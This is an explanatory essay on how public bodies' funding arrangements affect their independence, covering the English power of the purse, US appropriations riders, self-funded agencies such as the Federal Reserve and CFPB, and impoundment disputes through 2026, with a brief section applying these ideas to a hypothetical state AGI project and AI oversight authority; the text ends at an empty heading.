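# Self-financing and protection from annual budgets as safeguards for independent public bodies

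## What it means for a public body to control its own money

Funding independence is the degree to which no outside actor can cut, delay or put conditions on a public body's money. Most public bodies have little of it. A ministry or a food inspectorate asks for its money every year, and the legislature decides whether to grant it. But the Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, covers its costs without a vote in Congress, and many financial regulators fund themselves by charging the firms they supervise.

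Supporters of such arrangements usually argue that they prevent capture, in which a public body serves a private interest or a ruler instead of its legal purpose. Opponents reply that a body with its own money can ignore the elected legislature. Both arguments have a long history that starts with kings.

### The power of the purse

The "power of the purse" is a legislature's control over taxing and spending. In England it grew out of the Crown's inability to fund itself from its own income. Medieval kings lived mainly on income that belonged to them by right, such as rents from royal land and feudal dues. The jurist William Blackstone later counted eighteen such sources. The law professor Chafetz (2020) recounts in *Protecting Congress's Power of the Purse and the Rule of Law* that Parliament had little claim to direct the use of this income while it sufficed. But kings needed Parliament's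 consent for taxes, which they mostly needed for war, so members attached conditions. In 1425 they required Henry VI to spend the money they granted him only on the defence of the realm.

By the seventeenth century the Crown's own income no longer covered the normal costs of government. Charles I taxed without Parliament's consent, which helped cause the civil war that ended in his execution. Under Charles II, Parliament required that a 1665 war tax be spent only on the war and opened the records to public inspection. Two years later it set up a board to audit royal officials.

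James II could rule without Parliament because it had given him an income for life. A friendly Parliament granted him the revenues in 1685, but within months members had turned against him over his standing army and his plan to set aside the law that kept Catholics out of public office. In November the House of Commons voted not to consider giving him more money. A week later James sent Parliament home, and it never sat again in his reign. After the revolution of 1688 drove him out, Parliament replaced a perpetual tax on hearths with a land tax that it granted one year at a time, and it cut the main customs grants from life to four years. Monarchs have needed regular parliaments to renew their funding ever since.

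In France, by contrast, the assembly, called the Estates General, had granted the kings permanent revenues. As a result, according to Stiff (2020) in *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, a study for the research service of the US Congress, the Bourbon kings did not call the assembly once between 1614 and 1789. Even in Britain, some permanent royal income survived into the eighteenth century, and historians whom Stiff cites say the Hanoverian kings used it to influence members of Parliament. An independent income can therefore free its holder from a legislature and also help the holder influence it.

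American colonists learned the same tactics. In 1751 the South Carolina assembly refused to pay the rent on the governor's house after he had repeatedly vetoed bills. London responded to such pressure by paying some colonial judges out of imperial funds, which made them independent of the assemblies. The colonists then complained in the Declaration of Independence that the king had made judges dependent on his will alone.

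The US Constitution gives the legislature control over public spending. No money may leave the Treasury without an appropriation, which is a law that permits public money to be spent from a named source for named purposes. In *The Federalist 58*, a February 1788 essay defending the draft Constitution, James Madison called the power over the purse the "most compleat and effectual weapon" that a constitution could give to the people's immediate representatives. Madison wrote this famous line in reply to critics who feared that small states would use the Senate to stop the House of Representatives from growing with the population. He argued that the House could refuse to fund the government until the Senate gave way.

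He also answered the objection that the House would suffer from a stoppage too and might yield first. He argued that people who hold high office in small numbers and for long terms have more to lose from public disorder, so the Senate and the president would back down. He based this prediction on the British House of Commons, which had repeatedly won such contests. His argument applies less to a fight over one small agency, where neither side risks a general collapse.

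Congress's power over public money is again in dispute. White's *What Is Congress's Power of the Purse?* lists recent conflicts over student loans, a border wall, the defunding of federal programmes and funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis to regulate consumer lending.

### From authorisation to audit

An annual appropriation lapses after one fiscal year unless the legislature passes a new one. In the United States the fiscal year begins on 1 October, and budget preparation starts about eighteen months earlier. Agencies send their requests to the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which may cut or change them. The president must then submit a single budget to Congress by the first Monday in February, but Congress may ignore it. A few agencies can show Congress their original requests. *The Executive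 Budget Process* (Fiorentino and Riccard, 2022) gives the example of the commodity futures regulator, which must send its request to congressional committees at the same time as to OMB.

Congress normally passes an authorisation, which gives an agency the legal power to run a programme, and then an appropriation, which provides the money. The rules of both chambers are based on this order, but members can waive them. Stiff reports an official estimate that Congress appropriated $332 billion for fiscal year 2020 to activities whose authorisations had expired. An agency can therefore keep operating without a fresh authorisation, as long as it still receives money.

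The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* divides appropriations into three types: regular appropriations for the coming year, supplemental ones for shortfalls or new needs, and continuing ones that bridge the gap when Congress is late in passing the regular ones. Congress is usually late, according to the budget glossary of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. An agency whose appropriation runs out must stop the regular work that depends on it, except in emergencies involving human life or property. Congress can also attach riders, which are clauses that forbid or require a particular use of the money.

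After a bill becomes law, OMB releases the agency's money in instalments, generally by quarter or by project. This step, called apportionment, is meant to keep agencies from running out of money early, but Fiorentino and Riccard note that OMB sometimes requires an agency to take a particular action before it receives an instalment. A 1974 law restricts impoundment, in which the executive goes further and withholds money that Congress has appropriated.

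The agency then makes a binding commitment, for instance by hiring staff or signing a contract, and pays the bill later. Officials who commit more money than they have can lose their jobs or face prosecution. Finally, an inspector general within the agency and GAO from outside audit the spending.

An agency cannot escape this cycle just by charging for its services. Under the general rule GAO describes, fees go into the Treasury, and the agency may spend them only if a law specifically permits it. Every US government body that funds itself can therefore do so only because an earlier Congress made an exception.

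### Five questions about a body's money

The term "self-funded" is used loosely. Kruly (2013), in *Self-Funding and Agency Independence*, compares two agencies that could both be called self-funded. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, recovers its costs through fees on the industry, but Congress sets the total amount of those fees in appropriations acts. The board of the Federal Reserve charges the twelve regional reserve banks whatever it needs to meet its estimated expenses. Kruly reserves the term for bodies like the Federal Reserve, which need no budgetary approval from Congress. Here, too, a self-funded body is one that pays for itself from fees, levies or earnings without an annual vote on its budget.

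A public body's control over its money depends on where the money comes from, who sets the amount, who can stop the funding, who keeps any surplus, and who inspects the accounts. Statutes vary a good deal, so the entries below give the usual arrangement for each form of funding.

| Form of funding | Where does the money come from? | Who sets the amount? | Who can stop it? | Who keeps a surplus? | Who inspects the accounts? |
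|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | The treasury | The legislature, every year | Either chamber, by passing nothing; the executive, by holding money back | The treasury | State auditor, internal inspectors, budget committees |
| Advance appropriation (a vote held a year or more before the money is due) | The treasury | The legislature, ahead of time | The legislature, by a new law; either chamber, by refusing the next round | The treasury | As for an annual appropriation |
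| Earmarked levy | A charge on households or users | Government or legislature, often for several years | Whoever sets the rate; the legislature, by repeal | Usually the body, for the purpose of the levy | Whichever auditor the statute names |
| Industry fee | The firms under regulation | The body within legal limits, or the legislature | The legislature, by a new law or through a yearly limit | The body, the treasury, or the firms through lower fees | Whichever auditor the statute names |
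| Share of another body's income | The other body's earnings | Often the recipient, up to a legal cap | The legislature, by a new law; a collapse in the other body's income | Usually the recipient | Whichever auditor the statute names |
| Own earnings | Customers or investments | The body and its market | The legislature, by a new law; customers, by leaving | The body, unless the law makes it hand over its profit | Whichever auditor the statute names |

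Inspection is the easiest of the five to separate, because an auditor can examine a body even if nobody votes on its budget. American law already works this way for companies that the federal government wholly owns. They must file annual business-type statements with OMB, and GAO audits them. Such an audit cannot by itself take the money away.

### What happens if nobody acts

The differences in the fourth column depend on what happens to the money if nobody acts. An annual appropriation runs out, while standing funding continues each year until a law is passed to stop it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research institute, points out in its *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* that lawmakers often do change permanent laws of this kind, but those who want a change have to get it passed.

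The CFPB is a good example. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created it, also gave new duties to other financial agencies, some of which still depended on annual appropriations. Republicans in Congress opposed much of the act but lacked the votes to rewrite it. Kruly recounts that they could still try to deny those agencies the money for their new work, because they only had to refuse to pass a larger budget. They could not do this to the CFPB, because its director decides how much it reasonably needs and draws that sum from the Federal Reserve's earnings, up to a cap that Dodd-Frank set at twelve per cent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses.

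With every member present and voting, 218 of the 435 representatives can block an appropriation, even if the Senate and the president support it. To end the CFPB's standing funding, those 218 would also need a Senate majority and the president's signature. If the president vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The veto can therefore protect a body with standing funding, but it does little for one that needs a new appropriation, because vetoing a small appropriation does not provide a larger one.

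Refusing to pass an appropriations bill is a less precise way to punish an agency than these numbers suggest, because each bill pays for many agencies and blocking it also cuts off programmes the chamber's own members like. Chafetz treats this breadth as the source of the power, because the government cannot run without the bills and each chamber gets a yearly chance to demand something. Congress is more likely to punish a single agency by passing a bill that gives it less money, and the threat of a cut may be enough. Arthur Levitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, complained that Congress had many times held the agency captive by threatening its funding when constituents objected to a rule. Levitt was arguing for self-funding and was not neutral, but the pressure he describes is one way private interests can capture a regulator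 through its annual budget.

The designers of the CFPB had that risk in mind. Kruly observes that they gave up their own control over its money to reduce the chance that a later Congress under the other party would weaken it. Kruly calls this entrenchment, and it can equally be described as protecting the agency or as one majority binding the next.

### Independence from Congress and from the president

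A public body that doesn't depend on the legislature for its budget may still be controlled by someone else. An unsigned 2012 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, to which Kruly's essay responds, argued that self-funding shifts power to the president. When Congress can no longer punish an agency through its appropriation, the choice of who leads the agency matters more, and the president nominates that person. The CFPB's early history is consistent with this argument, since opponents who could not cut its money fought over its director instead, and the Senate took almost three years to confirm one.

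Kruly accepts this as the initial effect and asks what else protects these agencies from the White House. He checked eight self-funded bodies for five features. Seven had boards with several members, although cabinet officers sat on some of them. Seven could go to court without relying on the Justice Department, and six could send testimony or proposals to Congress without OMB's approval. Only three had a rule requiring a balance of parties. Only the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and the federal housing finance regulator had a statute that stopped the president from dismissing their heads without cause.

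From this he concluded that self-funded agencies were the most structurally independent in the federal government, though he admitted that he could find no consistent logic in which agency had which protection. The survey covers legal design and does not test whether these features limited presidents' influence in practice. Kruly cites other research showing that presidents usually gained a majority on independent commissions within nine or ten months. The legal protections have also weakened since he wrote. The Supreme Court struck down the dismissal rule for the CFPB's director in 2020 and for the housing regulator's in 2021. Neither ruling ended the agency's separate funding, so the president can dismiss both heads at will but their agencies remain outside Congress's annual budget, which puts them in much the same position as the colonial judges.

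### A builder and a restrainer

These problems also arise for two possible public bodies concerned with AI. One is an AGI project, a state-run or nationalised programme that builds and may sell artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The other is an AI oversight authority, which inspects, licenses or restrains the developers of advanced AI.

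The project would have something to sell. If its systems were good, its income would grow with their power, and, like James II in 1685, it might no longer need to ask the legislature for money. The authority would have no product, so its money could come only from taxpayers or from a law that made somebody pay, most obviously the developers it was supposed to restrain. That would expose it to the kind of threat that Levitt described.

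The two also differ in what happens if a legislature fails to renew their appropriations. The project stops building if it has no earnings, while the authority stops inspecting and the developers carry on.

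## How legislatures steer agencies through conditions on spending

A legislature that funds an agency every year can also tell it what not to do with the money. A condition in the annual spending law, called a rider, may block one regulation, one line of research or one kind of prosecution while leaving the rest of the budget alone. A body with its own income escapes most riders because its money does not come from that law.

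### How a rider works

Most American riders begin with the words "none of the funds". This wording comes from the rules of the House and Senate, which restrict making new policy in spending bills but let members narrow what the money is for. The Congressional Research Service's *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (2016) gives an early example. An amendment to a bill for fiscal year 1910 would have required the government to buy American-made material for fortifications, and the chair ruled it out of order. Members reworded it to bar officials from spending the bill's money on anything but American goods. The chair allowed that version, although its effect was much the same.

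A rider that follows these rules applies only to the money in its own bill and only while that money is available, usually one fiscal year. The underlying law stays in place, so the agency keeps its legal power to act but has no money to do so. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), an official who wilfully spends money for a purpose Congress has not funded risks a fine of up to $5,000 and two years in prison.

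Congress has to repeat the ban every year to keep it in force, and sometimes it does so for decades. Jason MacDonald's *Congressional Power over Executive Branch Policy Making* (2013) lists a rider that stopped the Indian Health Service from applying a 1987 rule on who could receive its care. Congress first passed the rider in 1988 and was still renewing it in 2009. Congress can also make a rider permanent by adding words that extend it to later years. It did this with the Tiahrt Amendments, which restrict what federal agencies may do with gun dealers' records and stay in force unless Congress passes another law to remove them.

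The president can sign or veto a spending bill but cannot strike out individual clauses. Ryan and Minkoff, in *Legislative Gridlock and Policymaking Through the Appropriations Process*, argue that presidents and legislators accept clauses in spending bills that they would reject as separate bills, because programmes lose their funding if the spending bill fails. This pressure failed in 2013, when the House tried to use a spending bill to defund and delay President Obama's health insurance law. The Senate refused, part of the government shut down, and the House eventually gave way.

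Presidents sometimes ignore a rider after signing it. Justice Department lawyers accept that Congress may refuse to fund a programme, but they hold that it may not use a condition on money to take over powers that the Constitution gives the president. When they think a condition does this, Stiff explains, they may advise an agency to spend the money and disregard the condition. Their objections most often concern foreign affairs, so most domestic regulators cannot count on such advice.

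### Gun research at the CDC

The best-known American rider is narrowly worded. It barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". In 1993 a CDC-funded study had linked gun ownership to a higher risk of homicide in the home. Good Morning America recounts that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main gun owners' lobby, reportedly pressed Congress to close the branch that had paid for the study. Congress kept the branch, but in 1996 it adopted the rider from Representative Jay Dickey, who accused the CDC of political advocacy.

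At the same time, legislators redirected money within the CDC's budget. An earlier bill would have cut that budget by $2.6 million, the amount the agency had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. The final act kept the money in the budget, but the accompanying committee report set aside the same amount for the study of traumatic brain injuries. That instruction did not legally bind the CDC, but the Congressional Research Service points out that ignoring it could have brought political consequences from the legislators who controlled the agency's budget.

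The CDC then cut back its gun research. Its officials told GAO, in a review published in 2017, that they had read the rider as banning advocacy, not research. They said they limited the research because the agency had lost an amount equal to its old gun research budget and they had learned that further cuts were possible if the work continued.

The experience of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, is consistent with that. Congress extended the rider to NIH and the rest of the health department in 2011, but NIH officials told GAO that they did not find it so limiting and continued to support research on firearm safety. NIH had not been the target in 1996, which may explain why its officials worried less.

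The two sides still disagree about what Congress did. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, argues that Congress never banned research and was responding to years of open campaigning by the CDC and its grant recipients. *Gun Violence*, a briefing from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, says the rider had a chilling effect that greatly reduced research. The rider's text did not ban research, but the CDC's own explanation supports the committee's claim about its effect.

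President Obama directed the CDC to study the causes of gun violence in 2013, and Congress noted in 2018 that the agency had the authority to do so, but neither step restored the research budget. Funding resumed only with the spending law for 2020, which gave the CDC and NIH $25 million to split, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020). Congress kept the Dickey clause. The Trump administration later proposed abolishing the injury centre in its budget request for 2026. CT Mirror (2026) reports that the administration wanted to leave such work to the states, but Congress rejected the plan.

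### Medical marijuana and corporate political spending

In December 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from using its money to stop states from implementing their medical marijuana laws, although marijuana remained illegal under federal law. The department argued that this condition protected only state governments, not the people who grew or sold the drug. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the department could not spend money on prosecuting people who had fully complied with their state's medical marijuana law, and it allowed defendants to seek a hearing to prove that they had.

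The court warned growers not to rely on the rider for long. Congress could drop it at any time, and prosecutors could then bring charges for conduct while it was in force, generally going back up to five years. Congress has renewed the rider repeatedly, but it expires with each spending law, so growers still depend on the next renewal.

The rider on corporate political spending instead stopped the SEC from making a rule at all. In 2011 a group of law professors asked the SEC to make listed companies disclose their political spending to shareholders. The SEC received more than a million comments, most of them in favour. It put a possible rule on its agenda but took it off again in 2013. In December 2015 Congress barred the SEC from finalising, issuing or implementing any such rule, and later renewed the ban.

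The SEC had already set the idea aside, so the rider was not the only reason the rule failed, but it did prevent later commissioners from finishing one while the ban lasted. They could still have asked staff to study the question, but they had little reason to draft a rule they could not issue. The House had considered the same tactic in a bill for fiscal year 1944, with an amendment to stop the SEC from issuing particular disclosure rules for the sale of oil and gas royalties.

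### How often Congress uses riders

These cases are famous and may not be typical. In *Limitation Riders and Congressional Influence over Bureaucratic Policy Decisions*, MacDonald (2010) studied two larger datasets, one of every policy rider in the bills that the House Appropriations Committee reported from 1993 to 2002, and one of every rider that forbade regulatory action from 1989 to 2009. MacDonald found that Congress used more riders when its majorities had reason to distrust the president's influence over agencies.

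MacDonald's 2013 study followed 105 separate riders against regulations from year to year. They lasted 4.88 years on average, but the median was two years, because a few lasted for decades. When a rider had begun under divided government and one party later won both Congress and the White House, Congress was 40 to 72 per cent more likely to drop it in a given year, depending on the statistical model. He found weaker evidence that riders lasted longer if the same division of power continued.

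Riders against independent regulatory commissions, such as the SEC, were the hardest to remove. MacDonald argues that Congress keeps these bans because even a president who agrees with it may be unable to change a commission's course. He reports that the yearly chance of removal was 83 to 89 per cent lower, although his published coefficients imply a reduction of slightly under 80 per cent and the margin of error is wide. If the finding holds, legal independence from the president does not protect against riders and may prolong them.

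MacDonald relies on individual cases to show how much riders changed policy, because counting riders does not measure this. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed raising the fees it charged pesticide makers for checking chemical residues on food, so that industry would pay instead of taxpayers. Congress blocked the increase with a rider, which it renewed through fiscal year 2004. By then Congress had passed a law with its own fee schedule. The rider gave Congress time to replace the agency's policy and stopped the EPA from raising more of its money from industry.

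A rider can also influence policy without becoming law. In 2001 the House voted to stop the Department of Transportation from processing applications by Mexican trucking companies to operate in the United States. President Bush threatened a veto, and negotiators dropped the ban in exchange for safety standards and $140 million for inspection stations. Studies that count only enacted riders miss such bargains, so they probably understate the influence of riders.

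Ryan and Minkoff counted the words in federal laws from 1947 to 2020 to estimate how much policy each contained. Spending laws, but not ordinary laws, grew longer when the president and the two chambers were further apart, especially after a new majority took over a chamber. Word counts are a crude measure, but the pattern fits MacDonald's evidence that Congress turns to spending bills when it cannot get its way elsewhere.

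### Democratic control or lawmaking without hearings

Supporters of riders can argue that each one causes little disruption, because Congress stops a single action, leaves the rest of the agency running and reconsiders the matter a year later. MacDonald sees riders as one of the few ways Congress can keep up with the growth of presidential power, since the president appoints the people who run most agencies. Riders can also protect an agency's work from the president. The Clinical Research Forum, a group of medical research institutions, welcomed riders in the 2026 spending bills that restricted the administration's planned changes to research funding.

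Critics object to how Congress makes these decisions. Devins (1987), in *Regulation of Government Agencies Through Limitation Riders*, argues that the appropriations process prevents legislators from fully considering or explaining a policy, though he accepts that riders are sometimes necessary. The Center for Effective Government, in *Policy Riders*, complains that legislators bury riders in bills of several hundred pages and calls for a public list explaining what each one would do. Nelson (2017), in *Unfaithful Execution of the Law*, goes further, arguing that riders that set policy for agencies are unconstitutional. MacDonald argues that they are constitutional because the Constitution gives Congress control over spending.

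Hidden clauses help lobbyists, who need to persuade only a few well-placed legislators and can rely on the rest wanting to pass the budget. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes in *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* that Dickey called himself the NRA's "point man". But lobbying cannot explain every rider, since the marijuana ban protected patients and small growers as well as an industry. Yearly expiry protects some agencies, since half of MacDonald's riders were gone within about two years, but it has worked less well for independent commissions.

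### Which money a rider can reach

An agency can be funded entirely by fees and still be subject to riders if Congress has to appropriate the fees. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment Appropriations* (2026), for example, gives the US patent office $4.956 billion and subtracts its expected fee income, which leaves an estimated cost to the taxpayer of zero. If fees exceed the appropriated amount, the office must send the appropriations committees a plan before it can spend the extra money. The SEC's fees also offset its appropriation, which is why Congress could use a rider to ban its political-spending rule.

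A rider that covers only "the funds in this act" does not restrict the money of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which comes from the Federal Reserve. To restrict that money, Congress would have to cover funds from every source or forbid the activity outright. House rules treat such a clause as new law and let any member object to it. In the early 1970s, the chair struck out a provision that would have stopped a federal bank board from moving one of its banks out of Greensboro, North Carolina, because the provision was not limited to the money in that bill.

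This obstacle is weak because the House usually waives such objections before debate begins, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and a clause that becomes law is binding even if its passage broke the rules. Careless wording can be a greater obstacle. One rider provided that no funds "in this Act or any other Act" could "hereafter" support certain public housing, but an appeals court held that it applied only to fiscal year 1999.

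Self-funding removes the yearly threat to an agency's budget, but Congress can still attach a ban to a spending bill that the president needs to sign. In 1996 legislators could change what the CDC studied by transferring $2.6 million and hinting at further cuts, without passing a ban on research, but they could not put that kind of pressure on the CFPB.

The main US agencies that deal with advanced AI have no such protection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology houses the federal centre that tests AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of AI chips. The 2026 act gives the institute's research account about $1.25 billion and the bureau $235 million. The paragraphs that fund them place no limits on AI policy, but Congress could add a limit in a single sentence.

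In 2025 Congress considered a related use of money against state governments, through a condition on grants rather than a rider on an agency. A Senate draft of that year's large tax and spending law would have denied some federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure to states that regulated AI. The condition was conspicuous enough to attract opposition from both parties, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

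## When the executive refuses to spend appropriated money

Even after Congress appropriates money for an agency, the agency still needs the executive to release it. If the president's budget office withholds the money until it expires, the agency is no better off than if Congress had appropriated nothing. Either Congress or the executive can therefore stop the funding of a body that depends on annual appropriations, without the other's agreement.

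Impoundment is the executive's delay or refusal to spend appropriated money. If an agency falls behind because it receives few applications or a contract goes wrong, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) treats this as ordinary delay rather than impoundment, as long as officials are trying to spend the money. A deferral deliberately postpones spending, while a rescission permanently cancels the money and requires a new law.

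Officials have some legitimate discretion over how to spend appropriated money. Most appropriations set an amount, a period and a purpose, and the agency chooses among the projects that fit, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) explains. Disputes over impoundment are about whether officials may use that discretion to spend far less than Congress provided, or nothing at all.

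### Nixon and the sewage grants

Presidents held back money long before the 1970s, often for weapons they did not want. Richard Nixon withheld it from domestic programmes he had failed to defeat in Congress. In October 1972 Congress passed a water pollution law over his veto. The law offered cities up to $18 billion over three years for sewage works, including up to $5 billion for fiscal year 1973 and $6 billion for 1974. Nixon told the Environmental Protection Agency to allot no more than $2 billion and $3 billion for those years, $6 billion less than the law allowed. He said in 1973 that his constitutional right to impound money was "absolutely clear".

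New York City sued, and in *Train v. City of New York* (1975) the Supreme Court ruled for the city without dissent. The government's lawyers argued that the words "not to exceed", which Congress had added late in drafting, let the agency allot less. The justices did not believe that Congress had fought for a large programme and then let the executive shrink it at the start.

The Court decided the case on the wording of one statute. The government did not ask it to recognise a constitutional power to impound funds, so the Court did not decide whether one exists.

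### The Impoundment Control Act of 1974

Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in July 1974, before that ruling and four weeks before Nixon resigned. The Act still governs these disputes.

A president who wants to cancel money must send Congress a special message that lists the amounts. He may then withhold the money for 45 days of continuous session, not counting longer recesses, while Congress considers the request. A bill to cancel the money gets a faster route through Congress, and senators cannot filibuster it. If Congress does not pass the bill in time, the executive must release the money to the agency and may not propose to cancel it again.

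A president who only wants to postpone spending must also notify Congress, and the delay may not run past the end of the fiscal year. Since 1987 the law has allowed deferrals for reasons such as emergencies and efficiency, but not because the president dislikes a programme.

GAO reviews the president's messages and reports any withholding that he has not disclosed. It cannot release the money itself, but its head, the Comptroller General, can sue for its release after notifying Congress and waiting 25 days. GAO has used this power only once, in 1975, and dropped the case after the administration released the money. In 2025 GAO found that the administration had broken the law by blocking money from a $5 billion programme for electric vehicle chargers, and the White House rejected the finding the next day, according to WBHM's *The White House rejects a watchdog finding that it's breaking the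 law*.

The ordinary procedure can work quickly when Congress agrees with the president. At President Trump's request, Congress passed a bill in July 2025 that cancelled about $9 billion, including the federal money for public broadcasting. No president had secured such a bill under the act since 1992.

### How a pocket rescission runs out the clock

Most annual appropriations expire on 30 September. A rescission request sent after 16 August has a 45-day period that runs past that date, even without a recess. If the president withholds the money for the whole period, it expires before he has to release it. Budget lawyers call this a pocket rescission. The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) points out that this reverses the default, because the money now lapses if Congress does nothing.

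GAO and the budget office, OMB, disagree about one sentence in the act, which provides that the money "shall be made available for obligation" unless Congress cancels it within 45 days. An obligation is a binding commitment to pay. GAO reasons that nobody can make expired money available, so the executive must release it early enough for agencies to commit it. OMB replies that Congress expressly stopped deferrals from running past the end of the year but set no such limit for rescission requests. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) sets out both readings.

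OMB has found a real difference in the wording, but its reading has an odd result. A president could not announce a delay in spending that runs past 30 September, but he could let the same money expire by asking Congress to cancel it and getting no answer.

Russell Vought, OMB's director, has accused GAO of changing its view depending on which party holds the White House. In *What is a "Pocket Rescission" and is It Legal?*, GAO acknowledges that its position has evolved and attributes the change to Supreme Court rulings and amendments to the act. GAO has held its present view on this question under presidents of both parties. That view dates from December 2018, under Trump, and GAO lists 2021 testimony under President Biden in support of it.

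### The foreign aid case of 2025

Trump sent Congress his first pocket rescission on 28 August 2025, 33 days before the fiscal year ended. It covered about $4.9 billion of foreign assistance in 15 accounts, and all of that money was due to expire at the end of the year. GAO calculated in its review of the request, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025), that the 45-day period for Congress to consider it would run until 23 October, after the funds had expired.

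Aid groups had already been in court for six months. In March a district judge had ordered the administration to make the year's foreign aid available. An appeals court partly lifted that order on 28 August. The court held that the groups could not use the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, to enforce the 1974 act, because Congress had given that job to the Comptroller General. It left open whether they could sue to enforce the appropriations law itself. Trump sent his request within hours, and OMB changed the apportionments so that agencies could not commit the money.

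The groups then sued on the question the appeals court had left open. On 3 September the district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the administration to commit about $10.5 billion before the money expired. The administration said it would spend $6.5 billion of that and asked the Supreme Court to let it withhold the other $4 billion. Roll Call's *Supreme Court allows US to cancel $4 billion in foreign aid funds* (2025) reported that the remaining $900 million of the request was for the United Nations and other international bodies and was not part of the case.

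On 26 September, in *Department of State, et al. v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition, et al* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order for the $4 billion. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient early showing that the 1974 act barred the groups' suit, even though they were now suing under the appropriations law. It also judged that harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs appeared to outweigh harm to the groups. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025) quotes the Court saying this was not "a final determination on the merits".

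The Court therefore left undecided whether pocket rescissions are legal, whether presidents have a constitutional power to impound, and whether private groups can ever sue over withheld money. In a dissent joined by two colleagues, Justice Elena Kagan objected to settling so much in an emergency order and wrote that no appeals court had yet ruled on the question (Howe, 2025, *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to withhold billions in foreign-aid funding*). The fiscal year ended four days later, so the temporary order largely determined what would happen to the money.

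If only the Comptroller General can sue, the 25-day wait becomes a serious obstacle. GAO could barely have sued before the money expired in 2025, and it could not sue in time over a request sent in the last week of September. The president also nominates the Comptroller General, although GAO works for Congress. The post was vacant in autumn 2026, when Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, told reporters that GAO's acting head was understandably wary of suing without Congress's direct approval, according to press reports collected in fedbudgetguy's budget log, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*. According to another report in the log, from 8 October, the White House had floated OMB's deputy director as the permanent head.

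### The cancellations of September 2026

The administration used the tactic again on 25 September 2026, this time mostly on domestic programmes. With five days of the fiscal year left, it asked Congress to cancel $810 million in 11 accounts. About $567 million of this was for helping refugees and other new arrivals. The House had already announced that it would not meet again until November.

Collins called the move illegal and said OMB must have held the money back for months to make it possible. On 29 September GAO decided that the administration had to spend the money, according to News From The States' *Congressional watchdog says Trump administration can't defy lawmakers to revoke $810M* (2026). The next evening two Democratic senators tried to pass a bill to undo the cancellation and ban requests within 90 days of an expiry date. The bill needed unanimous consent, and the Republican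 senator Ron Johnson blocked it, as Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) recounts. Republican leaders had earlier refused to ban such requests in the last quarter of the year.

Several groups sued within the week. California and six other states argued that the cancellation broke the spending laws, the 1974 act and the Constitution. An association of education grant recipients sued over $24.9 million for programmes that serve migrant families, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump's funding clawback* (2026).

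Housing groups brought the fastest case. The National Urban League and its fellow plaintiffs said in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the administration had cancelled $56.1 million of the $57.5 million Congress had provided for housing advice. They argued that the administration did this to punish them for their views, which would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. This claim does not rest on the 1974 act alone, so it may avoid the obstacle that stopped the aid groups.

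Late on 30 September, Judge Jia Cobb suspended the deadline after which the housing money would have lapsed, without deciding whether the government had to spend it. According to Miller's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump's efforts to cut $56M in housing funding*, the government objected that courts cannot override deadlines set by Congress. If higher courts accept orders like Cobb's, a president will gain much less from waiting until September. Otherwise, a group may win its case after the money has lapsed.

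By early October no court had ruled on whether the 2026 cancellations were legal. The administration had told the Supreme Court the year before that the 1974 act set up a dialogue between the president and Congress, which private lawsuits would disrupt. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which opposes the cuts, argues in *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds* that the timing of the cancellations undermines this position, because there can be no dialogue when the House has already left Washington. It also cites a clause in the act that preserves the claims of any party to a lawsuit over impoundment.

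### A wider change in control over spending

Pocket rescissions are a small part of what Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price (2025) call "appropriations presidentialism", the president's claim to a unilateral, central power to condition, delay or cancel federal spending. Their examples from the first months of 2025 include an attempted government-wide freeze on grants and other spending, a pause in foreign aid, and orders that moved payment decisions from civil servants to political appointees. Earlier presidents also stretched their spending powers, but the three law professors consider the scale of these actions unprecedented.

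About 30 per cent of federal spending depends on appropriations that Congress must renew. Lawrence and his colleagues argue that this money was more reliable in practice than in law, because agencies and grant recipients could expect Congress to renew it and the executive to pay it out. The executive's new practice of refusing to spend appropriated money weakens the expectation that it will pay. It also makes budget deals harder to reach, because a party that trades votes for a programme cannot be sure that the president will fund it after signing the bill.

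Congress tried to protect the 2026 appropriations with dozens of clauses on how the administration had to spend them. OMB's spokeswoman responded that the bills had not compromised any of the executive's authority to control spending. Riders have worked well when Congress wanted to stop an agency from doing something, but forcing an unwilling executive to spend is harder because someone has to sue.

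The three professors are wary of relying on judges, though. They warn that heavy judicial supervision of spending could move control even further from Congress and disrupt the programmes it was meant to protect. They want courts to examine the particular law behind each grant and Congress to defend its own power.

### The case for a presidential power not to spend

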